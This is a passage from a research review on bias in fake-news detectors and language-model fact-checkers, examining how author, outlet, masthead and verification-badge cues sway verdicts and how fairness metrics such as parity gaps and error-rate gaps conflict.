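Lai tested whether writing style explains why some models label real entertainment news as fake. He had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 real entertainment stories in the style of hard news and gave both versions to four models. If the gossipy style were the problem, the models should have labeled fewer of the rewritten stories as fake. DeepSeek made five errors on each version, because rewriting corrected three errors and introduced three new ones. GPT-5.2 went from 11 errors to 16. Nine of its verdicts changed, seven of them for the worse, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 18% of the time. So style probably isn't the main cause, although a test of 50 stories could easily miss a modest effect.

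The models' explanations suggest that subject matter contributed to their errors. Lai examined 85 wrong verdicts. In about a third of the explanations, the models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. In a quarter, they dismissed entertainment journalism as a whole, and a few explanations did both. These may not be the real reasons for the verdicts. Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of 155 errors, with no detectable drop in the amount of fake news it caught. The same instruction barely changed GPT-5.2's verdicts.

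### Changing who made the claim

In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) report the most direct test of an author cue. They took 8,243 claims from LIAR and gave each speaker a neutral, a male and a female job title, such as "assembly member", "assemblyman" and "assemblywoman". Six models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and several small open ones, judged every version true or false. The share of claims whose verdict differed between versions ranged from 9.8% for Qwen-3 14B to 35.1% for Llama-3.2 3B.

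Chalehchaleh and colleagues attribute these changes to gender, but much of the instability could be noise. The models ran on their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, and the paper does not report how often a verdict changes when the same claim is run twice with the same title. Lai's reruns of DeepSeek showed that such noise can be large. Llama-3.2 3B changed its verdict on 23% to 24% of claims whichever two titles were compared, as random variation would predict.

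Noise should push verdicts equally in both directions, so the imbalance between directions is a better measure. This imbalance was small. It was largest in Gemma-3 12B, where the share of claims called false was 3.3 percentage points higher with a male title than with a neutral one. GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant imbalance, and two models showed a very slight bias against women. A speaker's gender therefore affects verdicts somewhat, but far less than the headline figures suggest.

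Nationality can matter more, at least on political subjects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a language model or a person, sometimes with a nationality.

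Average agreement was above 90% when no author was given. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, at 6.2% overall and 24.4% on international relations. On international relations, agreement fell by 14.2% in Grok 2 and 2.6% in o3-mini. In one case, DeepSeek's score for a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

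These ratings measure agreement with opinions, so there is often no correct answer. The effect also depends on the topic. For the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person. But the text was the same each time, so the changes must come from the label or from noise, and averaging over thousands of ratings should remove most of the noise.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task where the text contains everything needed to make the judgment. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logic of news comments that carried labels such as "written by human" or "written by AI", and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. The labels had a much larger effect on the 505 people who did the same task. On a five-point scale, they gave comments with faulty logic 3.35 under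 the human label and 2.40 with no label. The models' result may not carry over to fake news, because a model is much more free to rely on the author when nobody can check a claim from its text.

### Changing the outlet's name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve language models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Most of the larger models consistently preferred some outlets and ranked them similarly. The smallest models had weaker preferences.

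Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with three articles per event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names, so a right-leaning article was more likely to be chosen under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little and sometimes strengthened the preference. *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026) finds the same pattern outside news, in agents that pick products, accommodation or scholarly papers.

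Impersonators could exploit preferences of this kind, since the model is given only a name. The preferences can also fail when the name looks unfamiliar. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the organisation's full name, but in only 53% when given its X handle.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, ran a similar test on models that read images. They made screenshots of news articles that differed only in the masthead and asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" over "no" was 99.8% under the *New York Times* masthead and 1% under the *National Enquirer*'s. They also wrote a well-sourced and a poorly sourced version of each article. On average, the poorly sourced version was still judged credible under a reputable masthead, while the well-sourced version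 was not under a tabloid masthead. The masthead outweighed the quality of the sourcing in five of seven models, and a named reporter's byline did so in none.

The question was about the source, though, so a model that uses the masthead to answer it is following the instructions. The model's ranking of the eight outlets also agreed fairly well with professional ratings. When Liao and Cao asked instead whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the masthead had almost no effect and the content had a large one. This suggests that part of the apparent bias depends on the question. Neither Liao and Cao nor Khan and colleagues asked whether a claim was true, so their results don't show how much an outlet's name would affect a verdict of "fake" or "real".

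The two studies reach different conclusions about whether an instruction can remove the effect. In Liao and Cao's study, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the masthead's effect by 89%. The studies used different models and tasks, and Liao and Cao's instruction specifies what the model should use instead of the outlet, which a request to be unbiased does not.

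### Cues in the evidence itself

Search gives a model better evidence than the text alone, but it also exposes the model to more source names. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), systems that search and write reports encountered misleading material from different kinds of source. Across six combinations of software and language model, they adopted the false conclusion an average of 61% of the time when the source had high authority and 46% when it had low authority. Format had a larger effect, with material presented as a research paper misleading them 61% of the time, compared with 44% for news articles and 38% for social media posts. Papers and posts also differ in layout and wording, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the label.

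Attributing a claim to an authority does not always make a model more likely to accept it. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) attached sources of rising prestige to dubious claims and measured how far four models moved towards the claims. When the claims were clearly false, all four moved slightly further as the source became more prestigious, up to the World Health Organization. When the claims were sweeping and absolute, more prestigious sources moved the models away from them. Longer reasoning does not reliably protect a model from being misled by authority. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 gave up a correct judgement on a chemistry question after reading a false statement with an authoritative citation, although such citations sometimes seemed to prompt more careful checking.

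A preference for reputable sources is reasonable when nothing else is known. It becomes a shortcut when the model has evidence against a claim but still relies on the source's name. Few of these experiments separate the two cases. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) finds that web search and reasoning are not enough for political claims, and that models need summaries of relevant fact-checks. But the prompts with these summaries also include the speaker's name. Swapping the name while keeping the summaries fixed would show whether the model still uses the name once it has the evidence.

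## Author status and verification as evidence

Swapping an author's name can show whether a model's predictions depend on the author, but judging whether they should requires records of what different kinds of author have really posted. These records are hard to interpret because data sets use "known", "certified" and "verified" for what may be different things, and the meaning of Twitter's badge has changed.

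### Why early detectors looked at the author

Tweets in 2011 were limited to 140 characters, so detectors had little text to work with. In *Information Credibility on Twitter*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011) used posting and reposting behavior to classify sets of tweets about trending topics as credible or not credible. A system for Arabic news from the same period checked an account's follower count and whether it was verified and had a biography and a website.

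At least one of these early systems was built to predict perceived credibility rather than truth. In a longer paper, *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (2013), Castillo and colleagues set out to approximate users' perceptions of credibility, using crowdsourced labels. A feature that predicts such labels shows what readers find believable. If readers trust a badge more than it deserves, a detector trained on their judgements will give the badge too much weight.

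The paper also describes how, after the February 2010 earthquake in Chile, Twitter users reported that a tsunami had hit Iloca and Duao. The authorities at first ignored the reports, which were true. A detector that gave most weight to official accounts would have been more likely to label them false.

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the largest early study of who spreads false news. It traced about 126,000 chains of retweets, involving some 3 million people, on stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged between 2006 and 2017. People who spread false stories had fewer followers, had joined Twitter more recently and were less often verified than those who spread true ones.

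The difference in verification was tiny, however. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the two groups with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic was 0.104 for followers and 0.125 for account age, but only 0.004 for verification. For a yes-or-no property, it equals the difference between the two groups' shares, so the share of verified users differed by 0.4 percentage points. With about 3 million people in the data, even a difference that small is statistically significant.

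A small difference in shares can still make a badge informative when few people have one. Suppose 0.6% of those who spread true stories were verified, and 0.2% of those who spread false ones. A badge would then be three times as common among the first group. But more than 99% of users would have no badge, and its absence would multiply the odds that a story was false by only

$$\frac{1-0.002}{1-0.006}\approx 1.004.$$

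These data provide almost no support for a detector that treats a missing verification badge as a warning sign. The comparison also covers everyone who helped spread a story, most of whom did not write it.

### How author status gets into the text

A detector that reads only text can use clues about the author. An article may include a byline, an official notice may end with the name of a ministry, and a reporter attributes statements in a way that most private users don't. Removing the names would leave the differences in style, and Xiao and Mayer point out that style and genre are hard to separate from the rest of a text once a model has turned it into numbers.

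Official news articles in FineFake, the English collection, are far longer than its social media posts. If the articles usually name their authors and the posts don't, a detector can also predict author status from length alone.

Chen and colleagues gave their detectors only the text in their 2024 experiments, yet the share of items that BERT classified as fake differed by 36 percentage points between the two author groups in FineFake. Some feature of the text must therefore correlate with author status. That feature may reflect the platform rather than the author. If known authors are more common on some platforms than on others, a detector that recognised only the platform could produce the same gap.

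### Opposite patterns in English and Chinese

In the English data of Chen and colleagues, items by unknown authors are fake more often than items by known ones. In the Chinese data it is the other way round. They don't give the size of each group, but it follows from the overall fake rate. For English, the share of known authors, $k$, must satisfy

$$0.486\,k + 0.632\,(1-k) = 0.556,$$

which gives about 0.52. The same calculation for Chinese gives about 0.12.

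| Data | Author status | Fake rate | Number of items (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Unknown | 63.2% | about 8,100 |
| English | Known | 48.6% | about 8,800 |
| Chinese | Unknown | 73.0% | about 21,200 |
| Chinese | Known | 87.2% | about 2,800 |

A detector trained on the English data could learn to treat an unknown author as a sign of fake news, while one trained on the Chinese data could learn the opposite. The mix of platforms is a more likely explanation for both patterns than author honesty, because Chinese authors are unlikely to become less truthful when they give their names.

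Among English items, the lower fake rate for known authors could come entirely from official news sites. Zhou and colleagues, who made FineFake, count 4,353 articles from these sites. The highest fake rate that Chen and colleagues report for any of them is 32%, for the *Washington Post*. They give no rate for the *New York Times*, which is also in FineFake, but if its rate is no higher, at most about 1,400 of the articles are fake. If all the articles also have known authors, at least 2,850 of the known group's roughly 4,260 fakes must come from its other 4,400 or so items. Those items would then have a fake rate of at least 65%, compared with 63% for unknown authors.

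In the Chinese data, only about 360 real items are by known authors. Weibo-21, the part collected from Weibo, has 4,640 real posts, so more than nine in ten of these must count as "unknown". Only 49% of Weibo-21's posts are fake, which lowers the fake rate for unknown authors. If all its posts count as unknown, the remaining items by unknown authors have a fake rate of about 91%, compared with 87% for known authors. Unknown authors would then have the higher fake rate, as in the English data.

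Both calculations depend on assumptions about which items have known authors. A table of author status by platform would replace these assumptions with counts, but the published statistics list each attribute separately.

### What "known" measures

Chen and colleagues use several names for the same two groups. The groups are "known" and "unknown" in the table of fake rates, and "certified" and "uncertified" in a chart of corrected errors. The example of the nun who invented a device for blind people gives a 63% fake rate for "unverified". This matches the rate for "unknown" in the table, so the two words evidently refer to the same group.

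Being known, being verified and being named in a data set are different things. Most people who post under their own names are known but not verified. An author can also be missing from a data set because a program failed to find the byline, which is not evidence of whether the person is reliable.

For the English data, "known" probably means that the record contains a name. Zhou and colleagues' description of the FineFake files lists 13 columns, including "author" but none for verification or certification. They write that the programs that collected official news articles also extracted the authors. Chen and colleagues could have looked up each author's status elsewhere, but they don't describe doing so.

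Even a named author may not be the person who made the claim. News sites supply at most 4,353 of the roughly 8,800 English items with known authors, so about half must come from social media or Snopes. When Snopes has summarised a claim, the recorded author could be the person who first made it or the fact-checker who wrote about it. If it is the fact-checker, the attribute has no bearing on the source's reliability.

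The Chinese records are even harder to interpret. To build MCFEND, Li and colleagues searched Weibo for each item's headline, or for five keywords if it had none. They treated every matching post as relevant and collected the profiles of everyone involved. The search returned about seven posts per item on average, including for articles from news sites or fact-checkers. The profiles belong to people who discussed the item on Weibo and may not include its author. A certified account that shared a false story to debunk it could appear in the same records as one whose owner believed it.

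PHEME, which Chen and colleagues used in 2024, is a better source for this question because it consists of Twitter posts, whose authors either had a verification badge or didn't. Their paper reports how the detectors' verdicts differed between verified and unverified authors, but not what share of each group's posts was fake, so it can't show whether verified authors in PHEME posted fewer false rumours.

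### How the meaning of verification changed

In *how lies spread online*, a summary of the 2018 study for general readers, the MIT Media Lab describes verified users as those "verified as genuine by Twitter". At the time, the blue badge meant that an account of public interest belonged to the person or organisation it named. Twitter did not check whether the account's posts were true.

A confirmed identity can still be evidence for some claims. If a post announces that a city's schools will close tomorrow, it matters a great deal whether the account belongs to the city. But when an actor claims that a vaccine causes infertility, confirming the actor's identity doesn't help readers judge whether the claim is true.

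In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company began selling the badge as part of a subscription. It removed most of the old badges in April 2023 and became X later that year. The blue tick, which used to show that Twitter had confirmed an identity, now mainly shows that someone has paid. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It found, among other things, that the badge's design deceived users because anyone could buy "verified" status without a meaningful check of who they were.

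Weibo uses different badges for verified individuals and for organisations such as companies and government bodies. A dataset with a single "certified" column records a film star and a ministry as the same kind of author.

X's sale of badges can mislead a detector that receives the badge as an input. Suppose that in the detector's training data, 30% of real posts and 10% of fake ones came from accounts with a badge. The detector learns to divide the odds that a post is fake by three when it sees a badge, and to multiply them by $0.9/0.7$, or about 1.3, when it doesn't. Suppose that after the sale, 20% of both real and fake posts come from accounts with a badge. The detector still applies the old factors, although the badge no longer carries any information about whether a post is fake.

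If the content of a fake post gives odds of 2 to 1 that it is fake, a paid badge lowers the odds to 2 to 3, and the detector does not flag it. The detector makes the opposite mistake with a true post that has no badge and whose content gives odds of 4 to 5 that it is fake. The missing badge raises the odds to slightly above even, so the detector calls the post fake.

The shares of fake posts and of real posts that come with a badge have changed, so correcting for a new overall rate of fake posts would not solve this problem. The developer has to relearn the badge's effect from new labelled posts or stop using the badge.

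Twitter's sale of verification badges affects a text-only detector less than one that uses author status. The sale did not change how reporters write, so a detector that recognises their style will perform as it did before. The sale does affect measurements of how fairly such a detector treats verified and unverified authors, because the groups in a new data set will contain different people. The date of collection matters as well as the date of the post, because a profile downloaded in 2024 may show no badge for a journalist who was verified when she wrote the post in 2016.

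There is very little direct evidence that fake-news detectors learn verification as a shortcut. FineFake, the main English data set for this question, doesn't appear to record whether authors were verified. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on topics and platforms missing from training, but left out author status because it has only two groups. The language-model experiments that changed a text's stated author varied job title and nationality, and those that inserted cues into the training text varied the author's apparent age and gender. A direct test would train a detector on posts from a period when the badge had one consistent meaning, then give it each test post with and without a badge. Without such a test, verification is a plausible shortcut for detectors that use account data and a speculative one for those that read only text.

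### Using an author's other posts on purpose

An author's record could be more useful than a verification badge because it consists of what the person has posted. Xiao and Mayer class author credibility as a proxy target, a signal that often correlates with whether a text is true but may not be enough to establish it. They also describe two ways such records can mislead.

The first is leakage, in which the training data reveal the answer. LIAR, a collection of PolitiFact statements, includes credibility scores for each speaker. If a speaker's score includes the rating of the statement being tested, it reveals part of the answer, or all of it when the speaker has only one statement in the collection.

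The other problem is circular labelling, which Xiao and Mayer found in work on troll and bot accounts. Researchers train detectors on published lists of such accounts, some of which investigators compiled partly from private information. Without that information, a troll account is in practice one that behaves like a troll or interacts with known trolls, so a detector trained on such labels learns the rule of thumb used to assign them.

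Wu and Hooi nevertheless built a detector that deliberately uses an author's other posts. Their method, Publisher Style Aggregation (PSA), adds information about the author to an ordinary text classifier. It imitates a fact-checker who reads a user's homepage to judge how credible they are.

1. The classifier turns the post, or the average of the post and its comments, into a list of numbers, $\tilde h$.
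2. The program gathers all the available posts by the same account and represents each one as a grid with a row of 300 numbers for every word.
3. It adds up or averages these grids position by position, so that the first words of all the posts are combined, then the second words, and so on.
4. A small neural network scans the combined grid in windows of three, four and five words and keeps the strongest response from each of its filters. The result is a list of numbers, $\tilde s$, that describes the author's style.
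5. The program combines the two lists and converts the result into a probability for each label:

$$\hat y=\text{softmax}\left(W_2^{\top}(\tilde h+W_1^{\top}\tilde s)\right).$$

Training sets the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. The method does not take the labels of the author's other posts as input, but training can link a style to its usual label.

Wu and Hooi tested PSA on events that were missing from the training data. Its best version reached 61.8% accuracy on Twitter15, 19.0 percentage points more than the best of eight published detectors. On Twitter16 it reached 64.9%, a gain of 20.6 points, but on PHEME the gain was only 2.9 points. PSA also works soon after a post appears, because it can use the author's older posts before anyone has replied to the new one. With only the first 10% of comments, it still reached 57.5% on Twitter15 and 60.7% on Twitter16.

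Part of the gain on Twitter15 comes from the simple classifier that PSA builds on, which already beat the published detectors. PSA added about 13 points. On Twitter16, PSA raised the same classifier's macro-F1 from 0.44 to 0.64, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

### Credibility or memory

The training and test data covered different events but, as far as the paper describes, could share authors. PSA could therefore do well by recognising accounts from the training data, without learning anything that would help with an unfamiliar author.

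The verified media accounts in Twitter15 and Twitter16 make this especially easy because each account's posts share features such as headline wording. A detector that recognises a news agency's style in posts about new events would gain accuracy, but the gain would come from both the agency's reliability and the way the collection was assembled.

Wu and Hooi chart the accounts in Twitter15 and find that most have posts with only one label, which they take as a sign that authors are consistent. But an account with only one post in the collection can have only one label, so part of this pattern would appear even if authors were not consistent. The chart would be better evidence if it covered only accounts with several posts about different events.

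For accounts with one post, the "author's other posts" are just the post itself, so PSA analyzes the same text in a second way. That could also explain some of the improvement, because PSA takes word order into account, whereas the simple classifier only counts words. Running the same network on each post alone, without combining an author's posts, would show how much this second analysis contributes.

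Adding up an author's posts gives the detector a rough measure of how often the account appears in the collection, because the totals grow with the number of posts. Averaging largely hides this. With the classifier that includes comments, adding scored higher than averaging by about 7 points on Twitter15 and 5 on Twitter16. On PHEME, where the classifier without comments did best, averaging scored higher. The number of posts an account has in a data set depends heavily on how researchers chose the posts, so an advantage from knowing it might not carry over to real use. However, the two methods also produce numbers of different sizes, which alone could affect training.

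The small gain on PHEME, which comes from a single source, also fits the idea that PSA benefits from how researchers put the two Twitter collections together. The comparison is weak, though, because PHEME's accounts may have too few posts to reveal a style.

When Wu and Hooi trained PSA on one Twitter collection and tested it on the other, it raised the simple classifier's accuracy from 46.6% to 64.0% in one direction and from 48.0% to 60.8% in the other. They removed events shared by the two collections but don't mention removing shared accounts, and many accounts could appear in both.

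Splitting the data by author would show whether PSA's gain comes from learning about credible writing in general or from recognising particular accounts. Each account would appear only in the training data or only in the test data, with events kept apart as before. The gain would persist in the first case and disappear in the second. Reporting accuracy separately for posts that go against their author's usual label would also show whether the gain comes with more errors on those posts, which include true posts by people who have often been wrong.

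Even recognising particular accounts could be useful on a real platform, where the same people post every day. The platform would need to check a sample of their posts individually, so that each account's record reflects what its owner wrote. Twitter15 and Twitter16 don't meet this condition because they label posts by event. The mislabelled post about Flight 17, for example, would count against its author.

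A platform would also have to avoid drawing strong conclusions from short records. One standard way is to mix an author's own fake rate with the average for all authors. If $f$ of an author's $n$ checked posts were fake and the average rate is $r$, the estimate is

$$\frac{f+mr}{n+m},$$

where $m$ sets how much evidence it takes to move away from the average. With $r=0.3$ and $m=10$, an author whose only checked post was fake gets an estimate of 36%, barely above the average. An author with 18 fakes in 20 checked posts gets 70%. Counting only recent posts would let an author who has become more careful recover, and would limit the damage when a trusted account changes hands.

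## Measuring unfairness between groups

Using an author's record can make a detector more accurate, but it can also count against a true post by someone who has often been wrong. To judge whether this is unfair, researchers need to compare the detector's errors between groups. They can do this in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same detector.

### Who bears the errors

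Most research on algorithmic fairness deals with decisions about one person at a time, such as a job applicant. In *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022) point out that a verdict on a post affects several people at once, and they distinguish four roles.

| Role | Harm when the detector flags a true item | Harm when the detector misses a fake one |
|---|---|---|
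| Authors and outlets | Lose audience and reputation | |
| Readers | Lose access to accurate information | See false information without a warning |
| People the item is about | Suffer too if they wrote it | Suffer damage from false claims about them |
| People who supply evidence, such as users who report posts | | See the system ignore what they know |

These people may belong to different groups, and a change that helps some of them can hurt others. Neumann and colleagues cite a press report that Facebook relaxed its standards after being accused of bias against conservatives, and no longer labelled some content that it would previously have labelled as misinformation. This spared some conservative authors from having their posts labelled, but it exposed conservative readers to more misinformation.

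Differences between groups can also grow from one stage of a system to the next. Many systems first select claims worth checking and then judge them. Suppose each of these two stages catches 90% of the fakes aimed at one community and 80% of those aimed at another. If the errors are independent, the whole system catches 81% and 64%, so the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 17.

Some readers start with less protection from false claims because fact-checkers are unevenly distributed. Neumann and colleagues count about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America and 19 in Asia. A system that searches for existing fact-checks will probably find fewer about claims that matter mainly to Asian readers.

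### Whether platforms and topics have a claim to fairness

Chen and colleagues concede that the law does not protect the attributes they study. They justify using topic, platform and author status by arguing that research on recommendation systems has already extended fairness beyond race, sex and age to other groups with a stake in the outcome. They also call for data sets that record legally protected attributes.

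A detector that is biased against a topic can wrong the people who write or read about it. Li, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual-Teacher De-biasing Distillation Framework for Multi-domain Fake News Detection*, give the example of a true disaster report. If a detector labels it fake, readers may respond to the danger more slowly. Those readers have a claim to accurate warnings whether or not they belong to a protected group.

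The fairness argument is more mixed for platforms. Someone who posts a true statement on Reddit has no control over what other users post, but a detector that relies on the platform can penalize that person for other users' false posts. An outlet chooses its own editorial standards, so it has less reason to complain if a detector is more likely to label its articles fake because it has often published false ones. It has more reason to complain if its share of fake articles in the dataset results from how researchers collected them.

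Platform and topic may also correlate with protected attributes. If members of a minority rely on a particular forum for news, a detector's errors on that forum mainly affect them. Checking for this requires data about people, which Neumann and colleagues warn can itself cause harm. Guessing users' gender, for example, can harm transgender people.

### The measures

In the formulas below, $\hat y=1$ means that the detector answers "fake", $y=1$ means that the label is fake, and $g$ and $h$ are groups. The demographic parity gap is the largest difference between two groups in the share of items that the detector calls fake:

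$$\Delta=\max_{g,h}\left|P(\hat y=1\mid g)-P(\hat y=1\mid h)\right|.$$

This measure ignores the labels. Error-rate gaps use them, by comparing each group's false positive rate and false negative rate:

$$\text{FPR}_g=P(\hat y=1\mid y=0,g),\qquad \text{FNR}_g=P(\hat y=0\mid y=1,g).$$

With many topics, researchers often add up how far each topic's rate lies from the overall rate. Li, Feng and colleagues use two such sums, called the false positive and false negative equality differences:

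$$\text{FPED}=\sum_g|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_g|,\qquad \text{FNED}=\sum_g|\text{FNR}-\text{FNR}_g|.$$

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the detector handles worst:

$$\min_g P(\hat y=y\mid g).$$

The earlier two-platform example shows how these measures differ. The fake rate was 90% on the forum and 10% on the news site. One rule classified items by platform, and the other used a content signal that was right 80% of the time.

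| Rule | Parity gap | False positive gap | False negative gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 80 points | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Content rule | 48 points | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Platform rule | 100 points | 100 points | 100 points | 90% |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The coin toss is the fairest rule by the parity gap, and the perfect detector is less fair than the content rule. The platform rule has higher worst-group accuracy than the content rule, although it flags every true post on the forum. The error-rate gaps show that the platform rule is the unfair one, but they need to be read alongside accuracy because the coin toss also has gaps of zero.

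### Why the measures conflict

The share of a group's items that a detector calls fake depends on its error rates and on the group's fake rate, $p_g$:

$$P(\hat y=1\mid g)=p_g(1-\text{FNR}_g)+(1-p_g)\,\text{FPR}_g.$$

If the error rates are the same in two groups, the difference between their shares is

$$(1-\text{FNR}-\text{FPR})(p_g-p_h).$$

When two groups have different fake rates but the detector has the same error rates on both, the parity gap is zero only if the false positive and false negative rates add up to 1, as they do for a coin toss. A detector that is better than chance therefore can't have both equal error rates and a parity gap of zero for these groups.

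Equal error rates also conflict with equal precision, which is the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of real items on both Reddit and CNN. In Chen and colleagues' English data, 76% of Reddit items and 10% of CNN items are fake. At those rates, the detector's "fake" verdicts would be correct 93% of the time on Reddit and 31% of the time on CNN. A developer could equalize precision by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a CNN article, but the error rates would then differ.

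Error rates are the better guide to who bears a detector's mistakes. Someone who posts a true story wants to know how often the detector flags true posts like theirs, which is the false positive rate. A reader who needs protection from fakes should care more about the false negative rate, the share of fakes that the detector misses.

### The gaps of existing detectors

Chen and colleagues report only parity gaps, some of which the table gives in percentage points. MDFEND and M3FEND are detectors built for data with many topics. MDFEND weights several small networks differently depending on the topic, and M3FEND stores a memory of what items on each topic look like. The researchers fine-tuned both language models, GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek.

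| Detector | English: topic | English: platform | English: author | Chinese: topic | Chinese: platform | Chinese: author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.3 | 86.7 | 37.2 | 55.6 | 49.9 | 18.3 |
| MDFEND | 44.1 | 92.1 | 34.6 | 58.3 | 53.6 | 14.2 |
| M3FEND | 44.4 | 86.4 | 37.3 | 60.4 | 51.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek | 39.7 | 82.1 | 30.1 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.3 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 51.9 | 53.1 | 18.6 |
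| Perfect detector (calculated) | 20.9 | 75.2 | 14.6 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 14.2 |

The last row is calculated from the fake rates for the whole collection, not taken from the paper's results. A perfect detector calls an item fake exactly when its label is fake, so its parity gap equals the difference between the highest and lowest fake rates. For English topics, the highest is 63.7% (society) and the lowest is 42.8% (health). The rates in the test set, which is a fifth of the data, may differ slightly.

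In English, BERT's gap is about twice that of a perfect detector for topic and two and a half times for author status, so BERT exaggerates differences that exist in the labels. For platform, a perfect detector would have a gap of 75.2 points, so most of BERT's 86.7-point gap could arise without any errors.

The gaps on the Chinese data are much closer to those of a perfect detector, and some are smaller. EANN, a detector trained to hide the event or topic from its classifier, has a topic gap of 40.3 points, compared with 52.5 for a perfect detector. Chen and colleagues count a smaller gap as fairer, but a detector can only get below 52.5 points by making errors.

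A gap close to a perfect detector's doesn't prove that a detector is fair either, because real detectors make mistakes. BERT was right 82.3% of the time in Chinese. By the formula above, a detector with that accuracy and equal error rates on every platform would have a platform gap of at most 39 points. BERT's gap is 49.9 points, so its error rates must differ between platforms. In English, a detector with BERT's accuracy and equal error rates would have a gap of 36 to 44 points, about half of BERT's.

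### What the parity gaps imply about errors

Chen and colleagues don't report error rates by platform, but their figures set a lower limit on some of them. MDFEND's English platform gap is 92.1 points, so it must have labelled at least 92.1% of one platform's items fake. If that platform was Reddit, where 76.3% of items are fake, at least 15.8% of its items were real ones that MDFEND wrongly labelled fake. Real items make up 23.7% of the Reddit total, so MDFEND mislabelled at least two-thirds of them. The minimum would be higher on any other platform, because more of the items there are real.

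At the other extreme, MDFEND flagged at most 7.9% of the items from one platform. If that platform was CNN, AP News, the *Washington Post* or the CDC, MDFEND wrongly flagged less than 12% of its real items, so real items from the platform at the high extreme were at least five times as likely to be flagged.

By the same reasoning, BERT wrongly flagged at least 44% of the real items on one platform, and GPT-4o at least 14%. These minimums depend somewhat on the test set's fake rates. If 80% of the Reddit items in the test set were fake, MDFEND's minimum would still be about 60%.

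The parity gap depends only on the two most extreme groups, so chance can inflate it. The more groups there are, and the smaller they are, the more likely one is to have an unusual result. The Chinese data have 17 platforms, and Chen and colleagues don't say how many items each contributes.

In Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper, four detectors labeled PHEME posts as fake at rates that differed by 40 to 51 percentage points between verified and unverified authors. Without knowing what share of each group's posts was actually fake, we can't calculate how large the gap would be for a perfect detector.

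### Errors that follow a topic's fake rate

Li, Feng and colleagues directly report error rates for four topics in Weibo-21 where the share of fake news is unusually high or low. The table shows the error rates for M3FEND.

| Topic | Fake rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 76.1% | 20.6% | 4.1% |
| Politics | 64.0% | 23.1% | 4.2% |
| Entertainment | 30.5% | 2.5% | 14.3% |
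| Finance | 27.4% | 5.7% | 13.7% |

The detector flags too many true posts in groups where most posts are fake, and it misses more fakes in groups where most are real. The other three detectors tested, including MDFEND and EANN, show the same pattern.

The samples are small. The figures for disaster posts are consistent with a test set containing only 34 true ones, of which M3FEND wrongly flagged seven as fake. Combining topics gives larger samples. By the same reconstruction, M3FEND wrongly flagged 19 of 86 true posts about disasters and politics (22%), but only 16 of 396 about finance and entertainment (4%). A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

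All four of these detectors use topic labels, but BERT, which is given only the text, has about the same overall disparity. The sum of its FPED and FNED over all nine topics is 1.04, compared with 1.10 for both MDFEND and M3FEND. This fits the idea that a detector can infer the topic from the wording.

These sums are hard to interpret because they grow with the number of groups. M3FEND's total is 1.10 on the nine Chinese topics and 0.59 on an English collection with three, but its average disparity per topic is larger in English, at 0.20 compared with 0.12.

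Chance also adds to the sums. If a detector's true error rates were 10% for both kinds of error in every topic, random variation alone would still give it a total of about 0.5 on a test set containing a fifth of Weibo-21, by a rough calculation. So about half of a typical detector's total on these data could be noise.

### Small topics and worst-group accuracy

Detectors may also do badly on a topic because the training data contain little of it. Feng and colleagues counted 2,615 posts about society in Weibo-21 but only 236 about science. They tested detectors that use text and images and found that average accuracy can hide large differences between topics. MMDFND's accuracy was 88.7% on all posts, 97.4% on military posts and 75.0% on science posts. On FineFake, DAMMFND's accuracy was 85.8% overall and 76.4% on conflict.

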